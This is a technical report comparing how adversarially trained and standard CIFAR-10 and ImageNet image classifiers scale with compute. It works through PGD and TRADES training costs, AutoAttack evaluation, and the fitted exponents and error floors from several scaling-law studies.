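# Why adversarial training gains less from extra compute than standard training

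## What is compared: the two kinds of training and their cost

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Standard training fits the network to ordinary labelled pictures, while adversarial training fits it to pictures that an attack alters during training to increase the network's error. Adversarial training exists because standard networks fail on alterations too small for most people to notice. Researchers report that extra computing power raises the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack more slowly than it raises the ordinary accuracy of standard networks. Most of the measurements come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and frog.

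One of its photographs, of a horse, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule lets an attacker change every number by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is written ε = 8/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The symbol ℓ∞ in the literature means that the budget limits the largest single change, not the sum of the changes. An altered picture that stays within the budget and that the network misclassifies is called an adversarial example.

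Adversarial examples are easy to find for a standard network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly (its clean accuracy) and 0.0% of them under attack (its robust accuracy). The top entry in April 2026, an adversarially trained network, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

### The two objectives

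Both kinds of training look for network weights, θ, that make an average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of picture x. Standard training solves

minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x, y)

and adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, solves

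minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The added inner maximum asks for the worst allowed alteration δ of each picture.

One step of standard training runs a batch of pictures through the network (the forward pass), computes the loss, works back through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight (the backward pass), and nudges the weights downhill. An adversarial step ends the same way, but first it has to search for δ. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats

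δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where the gradient describes how the loss changes with the picture, while the weights stay fixed. The sign function discards the size of each slope, so every colour value moves by a full step α, up or down. The clip pulls any value that has left the range from −ε to ε back to its edge. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range with two to spare. The weight update then uses the altered picture in place of the original.

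Danskin's theorem guarantees that a gradient at one altered picture helps with the whole min-max problem if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial pictures falls steadily during training.

Much of the later work uses a variant called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the robust error in two. Some pictures the network gets wrong even unaltered; others it gets right, but they lie within ε of a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

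L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum, over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's output and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. The attack no longer uses the label, but looks for the altered picture whose output differs most from the output on the clean one. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 with a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. Changing β takes no extra compute, so a study of how compute affects accuracy has to keep β fixed or tune it with equal care at every budget.

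### How robust accuracy is measured

Strictly, a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every allowed alteration, and nobody can check that exactly for a large network. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the network on more pictures (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

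Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the overstatement to two features of plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and its usual loss goes flat when a network is extremely confident, so the attack stalls and the network looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

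- PGD with self-adjusting steps on the usual loss
- the same on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For example, one RobustBench entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

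This report compares the robust accuracy of adversarial training with the clean accuracy of standard training, and the two start far apart. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 robust CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best standard model reaches 99.50% clean accuracy. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing progress because standard training has only half a point left to gain.

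### Counting the compute

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) of one training step in units of one forward pass. A backward pass that computes gradients for the weights takes about two units. Inside the attack, the backward pass needs gradients only for the image, so it takes about one.

| Operation | Standard step | Ten-step TRADES step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean output for the attack to compare against | – | 1 |
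| Ten attack steps, one forward and one backward pass each | – | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

The last backward pass counts double because the TRADES loss depends on two versions of each picture. Building the attack takes 21 units and the loss and update take 6, so the adversarial step takes about nine times as much compute as the standard one.

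The factor of nine depends on the training recipe and on how compute is counted. Counted the same way, the plain min-max loss needs 23 units with ten attack steps, a factor just under eight, and 17 units with the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), the 320-model study that reported the gap, counts the backward pass inside the attack as a full one, although it takes less compute. By that count, ten steps take 30 units and the factor is about eleven, plus 8% for TRADES. Some recipes need less compute. The three entries that RobustBench marks as fast adversarial training score between 43.21% and 44.83%, compared with 44.04% for the Mądry recipe.

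Bartoldson and colleagues also give a rule that a whole run takes about 7,822 FLOPs per parameter per training picture. Language models take 6 per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The attack accounts for only a factor of nine in this difference. The rest comes from convolution, which applies the same weights at many positions in a picture. The smallest network that Debenedetti and colleagues trained has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion FLOPs on a forward pass, or about 290 per parameter, compared with two for a language model. Multiplying 290 by 27 gives roughly 7,822.

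### A cost factor is not an exponent

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the usual form for language models as

L(C) = E + A · (C/C₀)^(−γ)

where C is the training compute and C₀ a reference budget. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. The rest is a power law: A sets its height and the exponent γ sets how fast it shrinks. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

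log(L − E) = log A − γ · log(C/C₀)

which is a straight line with slope −γ on a plot with logarithmic axes. To read the exponent, pick two budgets a factor of ten apart and see how far the line drops between them. With γ = 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about a thousand times the compute. With γ = 0.05 a tenfold increase removes 11%, and halving takes about a million times the compute. Small differences in slope matter a great deal.

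Suppose adversarial training followed the same law as standard training but used nine times as much compute per step. With a compute budget C, it would reach the same loss as standard training reaches with C/9. Substituting C/9 into the formula multiplies A by 9^γ and leaves γ unchanged, so the line on the plot moves right by a factor of nine, or about 0.95 on a log10 scale, and keeps its slope. With nine times the compute, adversarial training would match standard training at every scale, and each further tenfold increase would remove the same fraction of the reducible loss as in standard training. At equal budgets, the adversarial run would even gain slightly more in absolute terms from the next tenfold increase, because it would be on an earlier, steeper part of the curve.

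So the extra compute that the attack adds to each training step cannot by itself explain why adversarial training reportedly gains less from each further tenfold of compute, provided the number of attack steps stays the same as budgets grow. If larger runs also use longer attacks, the ratio of adversarial to standard compute per training step rises with scale, which changes the slope of the line.

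Language-model research has examples of both patterns. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with a version stripped of four refinements made since 2017, and found nearly parallel lines. But the older LSTM architecture needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times to reach 2.5, and a multiplier that grows with scale indicates a difference in exponent.

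Differences in exponent have seemed rare. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) tested several domains and found that better architectures and optimisers shifted the curve (there plotted against the amount of training data) up or down but did not change its steepness, which the exponent sets. Chen and colleagues report an exception in transformers that gain depth during training, which save a factor of 1.55 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹. If adversarial training has a lower exponent than standard training, that would be a less common kind of handicap than needing nine times the compute, and no fixed increase in compute would make up for it.

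Standard and adversarial training are also harder to compare than two architectures. An LSTM and a transformer can be trained to the same loss, so we can calculate how many times more compute one needs than the other. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are different quantities, so we can only compare how fast each improves with compute, and that slope depends on the measure plotted. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted accuracy as a constant times FLOPs^α, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a loss with a floor. In the accuracy fit, a nearly perfect standard classifier would also have an α close to zero, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

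### Where extra compute can go

A tenfold larger compute budget for adversarial training can be used in four main ways, the first three of which are also available in standard training.

- A larger network. Debenedetti and colleagues used WideResNets, the usual family in this field, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, which multiplies the cost of a forward pass by 7.4.
- More passes over the same pictures. They trained for 100 or 400 passes, a fourfold difference.
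- More distinct pictures, usually from a generative model. Going once through 100 million synthetic pictures costs the same training FLOPs as going 2,000 times through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, leaving aside the cost of generating them.
- More attack steps. In the count above, a TRADES step with k attack steps costs 2k + 7 units, so going from one step to ten triples the cost, from 9 to 27.

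A curve of robust accuracy against FLOPs depends on how the compute is divided among attack steps, network size, new pictures and repeated pictures. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss PGD reaches levels off after a small number of steps, so longer attacks soon stop making the training pictures harder. Training on a repeated picture takes as much compute as training on a new one, but the network may not learn the same amount from each. Debenedetti and colleagues varied all four uses of compute and kept the best result at each level of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues fixed the attack at ten steps, showed the network almost every picture only once, and scaled the network and the data.

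## The 320-model study that reported the gap

The claim that adversarial training gains less from extra compute than standard training rests mostly on one paper, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in December 2023 and presented at an ICLR workshop in 2024. They measured adversarial training with 320 runs on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They trained no standard classifiers, and their evidence about standard training is one sentence without a figure.

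### The 320 runs

Debenedetti and colleagues varied six settings:

- network size: four WideResNets, named by depth and width as 28-10, 34-10, 34-20 and 70-16
- loss: the plain min-max loss or TRADES
- attack steps during training: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10
- activation function, the nonlinear operation between layers: ReLU or the smoother GELU
- schedule: 100 epochs (passes through the training set), or 400 epochs with a running average of the weights
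- data: CIFAR-10 alone, or CIFAR-10 with one million synthetic pictures.

The options multiply to 320, so each combination got one run. Compute varies by a factor of 7.4 with network size and a factor of four with the number of epochs, and by the paper's count, ten attack steps take about 5.5 times as much compute as one. Together these give a factor of about 160, which matches the reported two orders of magnitude. The million synthetic pictures can't have added a further factor of twenty, so the runs that used them evidently processed as many pictures as the others, with fewer repeats.

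During training, the study tested each network against a 40-step PGD attack on part of the test set and used the result to decide when to stop. A long run is therefore judged by its best checkpoint rather than its last. The final score is accuracy under AutoAttack.

To see which settings mattered, they fitted a second model, an ensemble of 50 small decision trees, to predict a run's robust accuracy from its settings. They fitted it on 70% of the runs, and its predictions for the other 30% were close to the measured values. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging in runs without synthetic data, but those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when synthetic data was used. They also report that runs with synthetic data scale better with compute, though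 they judged this from a plot and did not fit separate exponents.

The grid cannot show whether longer training helps, because every 400-epoch run used weight averaging and no 100-epoch run did. The effect of four times the compute therefore can't be separated from the effect of averaging, which uses extra memory but almost no extra FLOPs.

### An exponent of 0.01

For the scaling law, Debenedetti and colleagues divided the compute range into 19 equal bins, kept the run with the highest robust accuracy in each, and fitted

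accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

The fit gave α = 0.01 and C = 50.86, with an R² of 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the selected runs.

The unit of compute behind C is unclear, but it cannot be single FLOPs. The cheapest run took about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them, and the formula would then give it a robust accuracy of 76%, when the best run in the whole study reached 60.14%. Ratios avoid the problem, because C cancels:

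new accuracy / old accuracy = (new compute / old compute)^α

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Over the hundredfold range of the study, the fitted curve rises from about 57.3% to 60%. Going from 60% to 70% requires multiplying compute by (70/60)^(1/α) = (7/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 5 million.

That last number is very sensitive to α, which the paper reports as 0.01, to two decimal places and without a confidence interval. The unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015.

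| True α | 60% becomes, with ten times the compute | Compute needed to go from 60% to 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 60.7% | 24 trillion times |
| 0.010 | 61.4% | 5 million times |
| 0.015 | 62.1% | 29,000 times |

The fit is good evidence that extra compute added little robustness within this grid, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much compute 70% robustness would require. Rounding alone can change that estimate by a factor of more than 800 million.

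Later results confirm that the fitted curve applies to the training recipes in the grid and not to robustness in general. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a network about a third deeper than the largest one in the grid. They trained it on 500 million pictures, compared with 20 million in a 400-epoch run (counting 50,000 pictures to an epoch). That took roughly 35 times the compute of the most expensive run in the grid, while the fitted curve predicts that the same gain would need about 700 million times as much compute as that run. They also had better synthetic data and divided compute better between network size and data, so their result does not show that the exponent was wrong for the recipes in the grid.

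Picking only the best run in each bin may also have flattened the curve. The best of forty runs tends to beat the best of five, even if extra compute does nothing. If "equal" bins means equal on a linear scale, which the paper does not specify, all forty of the 100-epoch runs with the smallest network land in the lowest-compute bin, while only a handful of runs reach the highest. That would favor the low-compute end. Bins that are equal on a logarithmic scale would spread the runs more evenly. The method is common, and *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) used it for models that match pictures with text.

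### The shortfall against the published recipe

The most compute-intensive recipe in the grid copies one that Gowal and colleagues published in 2021: the 70-16 network with GELU, TRADES with ten attack steps, 400 epochs, weight averaging and a million synthetic images. Gowal and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%, slightly less than the best run in their own grid. They wrote their training code from scratch, checked it against the released code and followed published advice on reproducing the result, but could not match the reported accuracy.

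On the study's own curve, making up a shortfall of 3.66 points would take nearly 400 times the compute, which is more than the whole range the study covered. Implementation details that nobody has identified therefore had a larger effect on robust accuracy than all of the study's variation in compute.

The effect on α depends on which runs fell short. If every run lost the same proportion of its accuracy, α stays the same, but if the large networks lost more, the true slope is steeper. For example, if 57.3% is correct for the low-compute end of the curve but the high-compute end should have reached 63.58%, α would be about 0.023, and going from 60% to 70% would take a little under a thousand times the compute instead of 5 million times. The paper reports the comparison only for the one large recipe, so it doesn't establish which case applies.

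The paper interprets the episode as a sign that adversarial training recipes are brittle. It lists the failure to reproduce the result among its limitations, along with the small, low-resolution dataset and the lack of repeated runs. It justifies the last two by the compute required, since a single run of the most compute-intensive recipe took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

### Accuracy and error give different answers

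Debenedetti and colleagues write that "much higher growth rates hold" for standard training, but they don't give a figure. It may be in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), from which they took the form of their equation.

Thompson and colleagues collected results from 1,058 papers in five areas. For image classification they used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and plotted each published model's error rate against the FLOPs it needs to process one picture. The slope on logarithmic axes was −0.11, which they express as compute growing with the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from the 7th to the 13.9th power. Expressed the same way, α = 0.01 means that compute grows with the hundredth power of robust accuracy.

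Nine against a hundred looks like a huge gap, but the two numbers measure different things. Performance in the ImageNet analysis means a low error rate, and in the robustness study it means high accuracy. At any given accuracy A, one exponent converts into the other:

b = α × A / (1 − A)

where b is the exponent with which the error falls. To see why, raise accuracy by one percent of its value. At 60% accuracy that is 0.6 points out of the 40 points of error that remain, so the error falls by 1.5%. At 95% accuracy it is 0.95 points out of 5, and the error falls by 19%. The same α therefore stands for very different progress depending on how much error is left. For the robust classifiers near 60%, α = 0.01 corresponds to b = 0.015, or compute growing with roughly the 67th power of performance in the ImageNet notation.

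As accuracy nears 100%, α falls toward zero even if each tenfold increase in compute still removes the same share of the remaining errors. A power law in accuracy with a fixed α doesn't account for this limit. With α fixed at 0.01, it predicts accuracy above 100% once compute exceeds about 10²² times the budget that gives 60%. A power law in error avoids this problem because its predicted error approaches zero but never goes below it.

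This is why other scaling studies have mostly used error. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a year before the 320-model study, fitted the error under attack of adversarially trained networks as a function of the FLOPs in a forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted ImageNet error as a function of training compute, with an added term for the error of random guessing.

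### How standard image classifiers scale

The closest published match to the robustness study is Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, which uses the same dataset. Jordan tuned three standard training recipes to reach accuracy targets as fast as possible. The recipes reached 94.01% with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, 95.01% with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and 96.05% with 7.2 × 10¹⁵, and Jordan notes that error against FLOPs is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Twenty times the compute cut the error from 5.99% to 3.95%, which gives b = 0.14. Using accuracy instead of error, the same three results give α = 0.007.

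Measured by accuracy, standard training on CIFAR-10 has a lower exponent than the 0.01 that Debenedetti and colleagues reported for adversarial training. In percentage points, the two gain about the same amount from ten times the compute, 1.6 points for standard training and 1.4 for adversarial training. Measured by error, the exponent for standard training is about nine times as large, because ten times the compute removes 27% of the remaining errors, compared with 3.5% for adversarial training.

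The error exponent comes from only three points, and the recipes differ in more than size. The 96% version has extra layers and an additional form of data augmentation. All three classify several shifted or mirrored copies of each test picture and combine the outputs, but the exponent hardly changes without this step (0.145). The compute ranges also do not overlap, since Jordan's largest run used about one fortieth of the FLOPs of the smallest adversarial run.

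Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied network size and the amount of data separately. Away from the level of random guessing, their formula for the error of a standard classifier is a sum of three parts,

error ∝ n^(−α₁) + b₁ · m^(−β₁) + c

where n is the number of training pictures, m the number of parameters and c a floor. On CIFAR-10 they found an exponent of 0.66 for data and 0.53 for network size, with a floor of practically zero. At a fixed number of epochs, training compute is proportional to m × n. If both grow in the best proportion, the error falls with compute to the power 0.66 × 0.53 / (0.66 + 0.53), or 0.29, which means that ten times the compute halves the error.

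That is twice Jordan's exponent, and I don't expect it to hold far beyond the measured range. The data exponent comes from training on fractions of CIFAR-10 as small as one thirty-second, where additional images help most. Extending the curve upward would require more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

The widest range of compute comes from Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They trained vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of a picture, with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion pictures. After further training on ImageNet, the error of the best models follows a curve that the published version of *Scaling Vision Transformers* gives as

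E = 0.09 + 0.26 × (C + 0.01)^(−0.35)

with C in days of work by one core of a Google TPUv3 chip. This curve makes it possible to follow both exponents over four orders of magnitude.

| Compute (core-days) | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Exponent in error | Exponent in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | 65.1% to 79.4% | 0.23 | 0.086 |
| 10 to 100 | 79.4% to 85.8% | 0.16 | 0.034 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 85.8% to 88.7% | 0.10 | 0.014 |
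| 1,000 to 10,000 | 88.7% to 90.0% | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The accuracy exponent α for one family of standard classifiers thus ranges from 0.086 to 0.006, depending on where along the curve it is measured. An α of 0.01 is ordinary for a standard classifier near its accuracy limit but very low for one at 65% accuracy, which is the fairer comparison for robust classifiers at 60%.

The next table compares the published figures. Where a study reports only one of the two exponents, the other is calculated with the conversion formula, using the accuracy shown.

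| Study | Accuracy | Compute measured as | Exponent in error | Exponent in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | robust, CIFAR-10, 60% | training FLOPs | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Jordan | clean, CIFAR-10, 94–96% | training FLOPs | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | clean, CIFAR-10, 95% | parameters × pictures | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| Thompson and colleagues | clean, ImageNet, 88.5% | FLOPs per picture | 0.11 | 0.014 |
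| Zhai and colleagues | clean, ImageNet, 65–90% | chip time | 0.23 to 0.05 | 0.086 to 0.006 |

When measured in error, every standard figure is 3 to 20 times the robust one, which supports the direction of Debenedetti and colleagues' claim. When measured in accuracy, as they did, the robust figure is in the middle of the range and there is no general gap to explain.

The ImageNet exponent of 0.11 deserves less weight than the others because it relates error to the compute used to run a model, not to train it. Thompson and colleagues also estimated training compute from the hardware and training time that papers reported. They found an exponent of 0.07, which means that the compute needed grows with roughly the 14th power of the reduction in error. Their data combine many architectures and years, and compute explains only 43% of the variation. They wanted to include CIFAR-10, but too few papers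 on it reported their compute.

### A low exponent or a high floor

Zhai and colleagues fitted a curve with an exponent of 0.35, but between 1,000 and 10,000 core-days the total error falls with an exponent of only 0.05, because most of the remaining error by then is the 9% floor, which compute does not reduce. The small slope of total error in the robust results may therefore come from either a small exponent or a high floor.

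The formula that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted has no floor. Suppose robust error had a floor of 37% under their recipes. Between the two ends of their curve, total error falls from 42.7% to 40%, so the part above the floor falls from 5.7 points to 3. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, that drop gives an exponent of 0.14, the same as Jordan's for standard training. On this reading, adversarial training responds to compute as standard training does, but on a much smaller share of its errors, and no amount of compute would reach 70% robust accuracy. If there is no floor and the error follows a pure power law with b = 0.015, reaching 70% takes about 200 million times the compute, while the accuracy law gives 5 million times. Over the range of compute studied, the three curves differ by a few tenths of a point, too little for 19 single runs to distinguish them.

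An error floor estimated this way is a limit of the training recipe and its data, not of the task. The ImageNet fit of Rosenfeld and colleagues implies an irreducible error of about 20% for the networks they trained, but two years later the best vision transformer had an error of 9.55%. Later robust networks have also had errors well below the hypothetical floor of 37%.

The data behind the two kinds of exponent also differ. In the 320-model grid, compute grew through larger networks, longer attacks and more epochs, while the number of distinct pictures took only two values. Zhai and colleagues let the data grow with compute. They tested one of their larger models, with 303 million parameters, by fitting a simple classifier on top of it with ten ImageNet pictures per class. Training the model ten times longer raised its accuracy on this test from 76.8% to 81.5% when it had 3 billion training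 pictures, but lowered it from 72.2% to 67.2% when it had 30 million. Standard training can also waste compute if the data stay fixed, so part of the reported gap may come from comparing adversarial training on fixed data with standard training on growing data. This objection doesn't apply to Jordan's recipes, which all use the same 50,000 photographs.

### What a matched comparison would need

The easiest improvement would be to add the missing standard-training runs. Standard training has no attack steps and no choice between the min-max loss and TRADES, which leaves 4 network sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 schedules and 2 datasets, or 32 runs. These would take less than 2% of the compute used for the 320 adversarial runs. Debenedetti and colleagues made their code and results public, so anyone could refit the adversarial results in terms of error, with an error floor, without training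 new models.

Those 32 runs would settle whether the same networks on the same pictures scale differently with and without an attack. But they would still compare standard classifiers at about 95% accuracy with robust ones at about 60%. Intermediate perturbation budgets would help, because adversarial training is standard training at ε = 0, and robust accuracy falls gradually as ε rises towards 8/255. Measuring exponents and floors at budgets such as 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 would show whether the slope changes steadily with the strength of the attack. One could also make the standard task harder, with more classes or fewer pictures per class, until clean accuracy starts near 60%.

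Both kinds of training would need the same number of distinct images at each budget and equally careful tuning of the learning rate, the schedule and, for TRADES, the weight β. Each bin should hold the same number of runs, with several random seeds for each setting, because differences of a point or two decide the result. Compute should span more than a factor of 160 so that the fit can separate an exponent from a floor. The attack should use the same number of steps throughout.

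Clean accuracy also needs to be tracked because it trades off against robust accuracy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a preregistered study of language-model classifiers, fixes the goal instead of the compute budget. It measures the total compute, including the search for adversarial examples, that a defence needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10% or less while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. An image study could similarly measure how much compute each further cut in robust error takes at a fixed clean accuracy.

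## Scaling laws for the loss of robust classifiers

The 320-run grid covered too little compute and too few distinct images to distinguish a low exponent from a high floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues published a scaling law that estimates the exponent and the floor separately. Under this law, ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, slightly less than in language models. The floor is high, which explains much of why extra compute seems to help so little.

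### Training on fresh pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. Most of the pictures came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, and the team deliberately lowered the quality by cutting the number of steps from 20 to 5. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures that is zero when the statistics match. The seven generator settings had FIDs from 1.65 (best) to 35.54. Four settings supplied up to 100 million pictures and the other three up to 30 million. With one extra run, this made 233 combinations of network and dataset.

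Each network saw almost every image only once, so a longer run always meant more data, as is usual in language-model studies. Some images were repeated when interrupted jobs restarted, but the repeats made no difference in a check.

The TRADES weight β stayed at 5, and the learning rate and batch size came from a separate tuning study. The law describes the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10's real test images after a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under that attack is about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

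### The three terms

The law has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and doubling N cuts it by 15%. The second is the loss due to the limited number of pictures, and doubling D also cuts it by 15%. E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

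Picture quality enters by changing two of the constants:

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

With perfect generated images (FID = 0), the loss floor is 0.48 and B′ is 9.89. With the best real generator, the floor rises to 0.56 and B′ falls to 7.5. At an FID of 6.79, the floor reaches 0.67 and B′ falls to 5.6. The lower B′ means that generating more images reduces the loss by less when the images are poor.

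The team fitted the five main constants to runs on the best pictures and the two quality exponents to runs on three other generators. They used the resulting law to predict the loss on two generators left out of the fit. The law fits poorly when the worst pictures are included, so the team also tried a more complicated formula in which the benefit of extra pictures runs out early if their quality is poor. Fitting that formula gave α = 0.24, β = 0.22 and E = 0.52.

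FID may be only a rough measure of what makes synthetic images useful. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on a diffusion model's images and also trained them to match the model's internal activations. With the same million synthetic images, and therefore the same FID, matching the activations raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. They suggest that image quality might not be the main reason synthetic data helps.

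### The compute exponent

N and D compete for the same budget. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs, a rule that was never more than 1% off in these runs, so the best division of a budget C minimises

A/N^α + B/D^β subject to N · D = C/7822

At the optimum, a 1% larger network with 1% fewer pictures leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The two terms therefore shrink in proportion as the budget grows. Solving for N and D gives

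N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

or C^0.49 and C^0.51, so network and dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. Putting N back into the first term gives the exponent for compute:

γ = αβ/(α+β) = 0.24 × 0.23 / 0.47 = 0.117

Ten times the compute thus removes 24% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.117), or roughly 370 times the compute.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had fitted the same formula to language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so γ = 0.15 and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data and got α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, so γ = 0.18 and halving the loss takes about 50 times the compute. Both values of γ are higher than the one for robust classifiers, but these two careful fits to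 the same runs differ from each other by almost as much as the lower one differs from the robust value.

The comparison is also loose because one law predicts the loss on next-token prediction in text and the other a mixture of clean and attacked loss on small photographs. The difference could therefore come from the data or the architecture rather than the attack. Standard training on the same synthetic pictures would be a fairer reference, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit a law for it. Among the image classifiers in the previous section, the exponents for reducible error were 0.35 (Zhai and colleagues, on ImageNet) and 0.29 (Rosenfeld and colleagues, on CIFAR-10), though Jordan's three CIFAR-10 recipes gave only 0.14 with no floor. Most of this evidence points to a lower exponent for adversarial training, but it does not establish how much lower.

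### What ten times the compute buys

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs on the best pictures:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs and perfect pictures, the optimum is a network of 112 million parameters trained on 1.14 billion pictures. The size term is 6.69/N^0.24 = 0.078 and the data term is 9.89/D^0.23 = 0.082. Adding E gives a loss of 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 77.8%. The next table gives the results for other budgets and for the best real generator.

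| Training FLOPs | Loss (FID 0) | Accuracy (FID 0) | Accuracy (FID 1.65) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | 0.69 | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| 10²¹ | 0.64 | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 80.6% | 75.7% |
| 10²³ | 0.57 | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.53 | 85.7% | 80.2% |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 89.8% | 83.7% |

Starting from 10²¹ FLOPs, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 2.8 points with images from a perfect generator and 2.5 with images from the best real one. The second tenfold increase adds 2.2 and 1.9 points, respectively. At 10²¹ FLOPs, switching from the best real generator to a perfect one adds 4.5 points, which is more than the first tenfold increase in compute adds.

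The irreducible loss, E, limits the gains from extra compute, as it did for the ImageNet classifiers of Zhai and colleagues. At 10²¹ FLOPs and FID 0, E makes up 75% of the loss, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only 6% of the total. The log-log slope of the total loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.117 for the loss above E.

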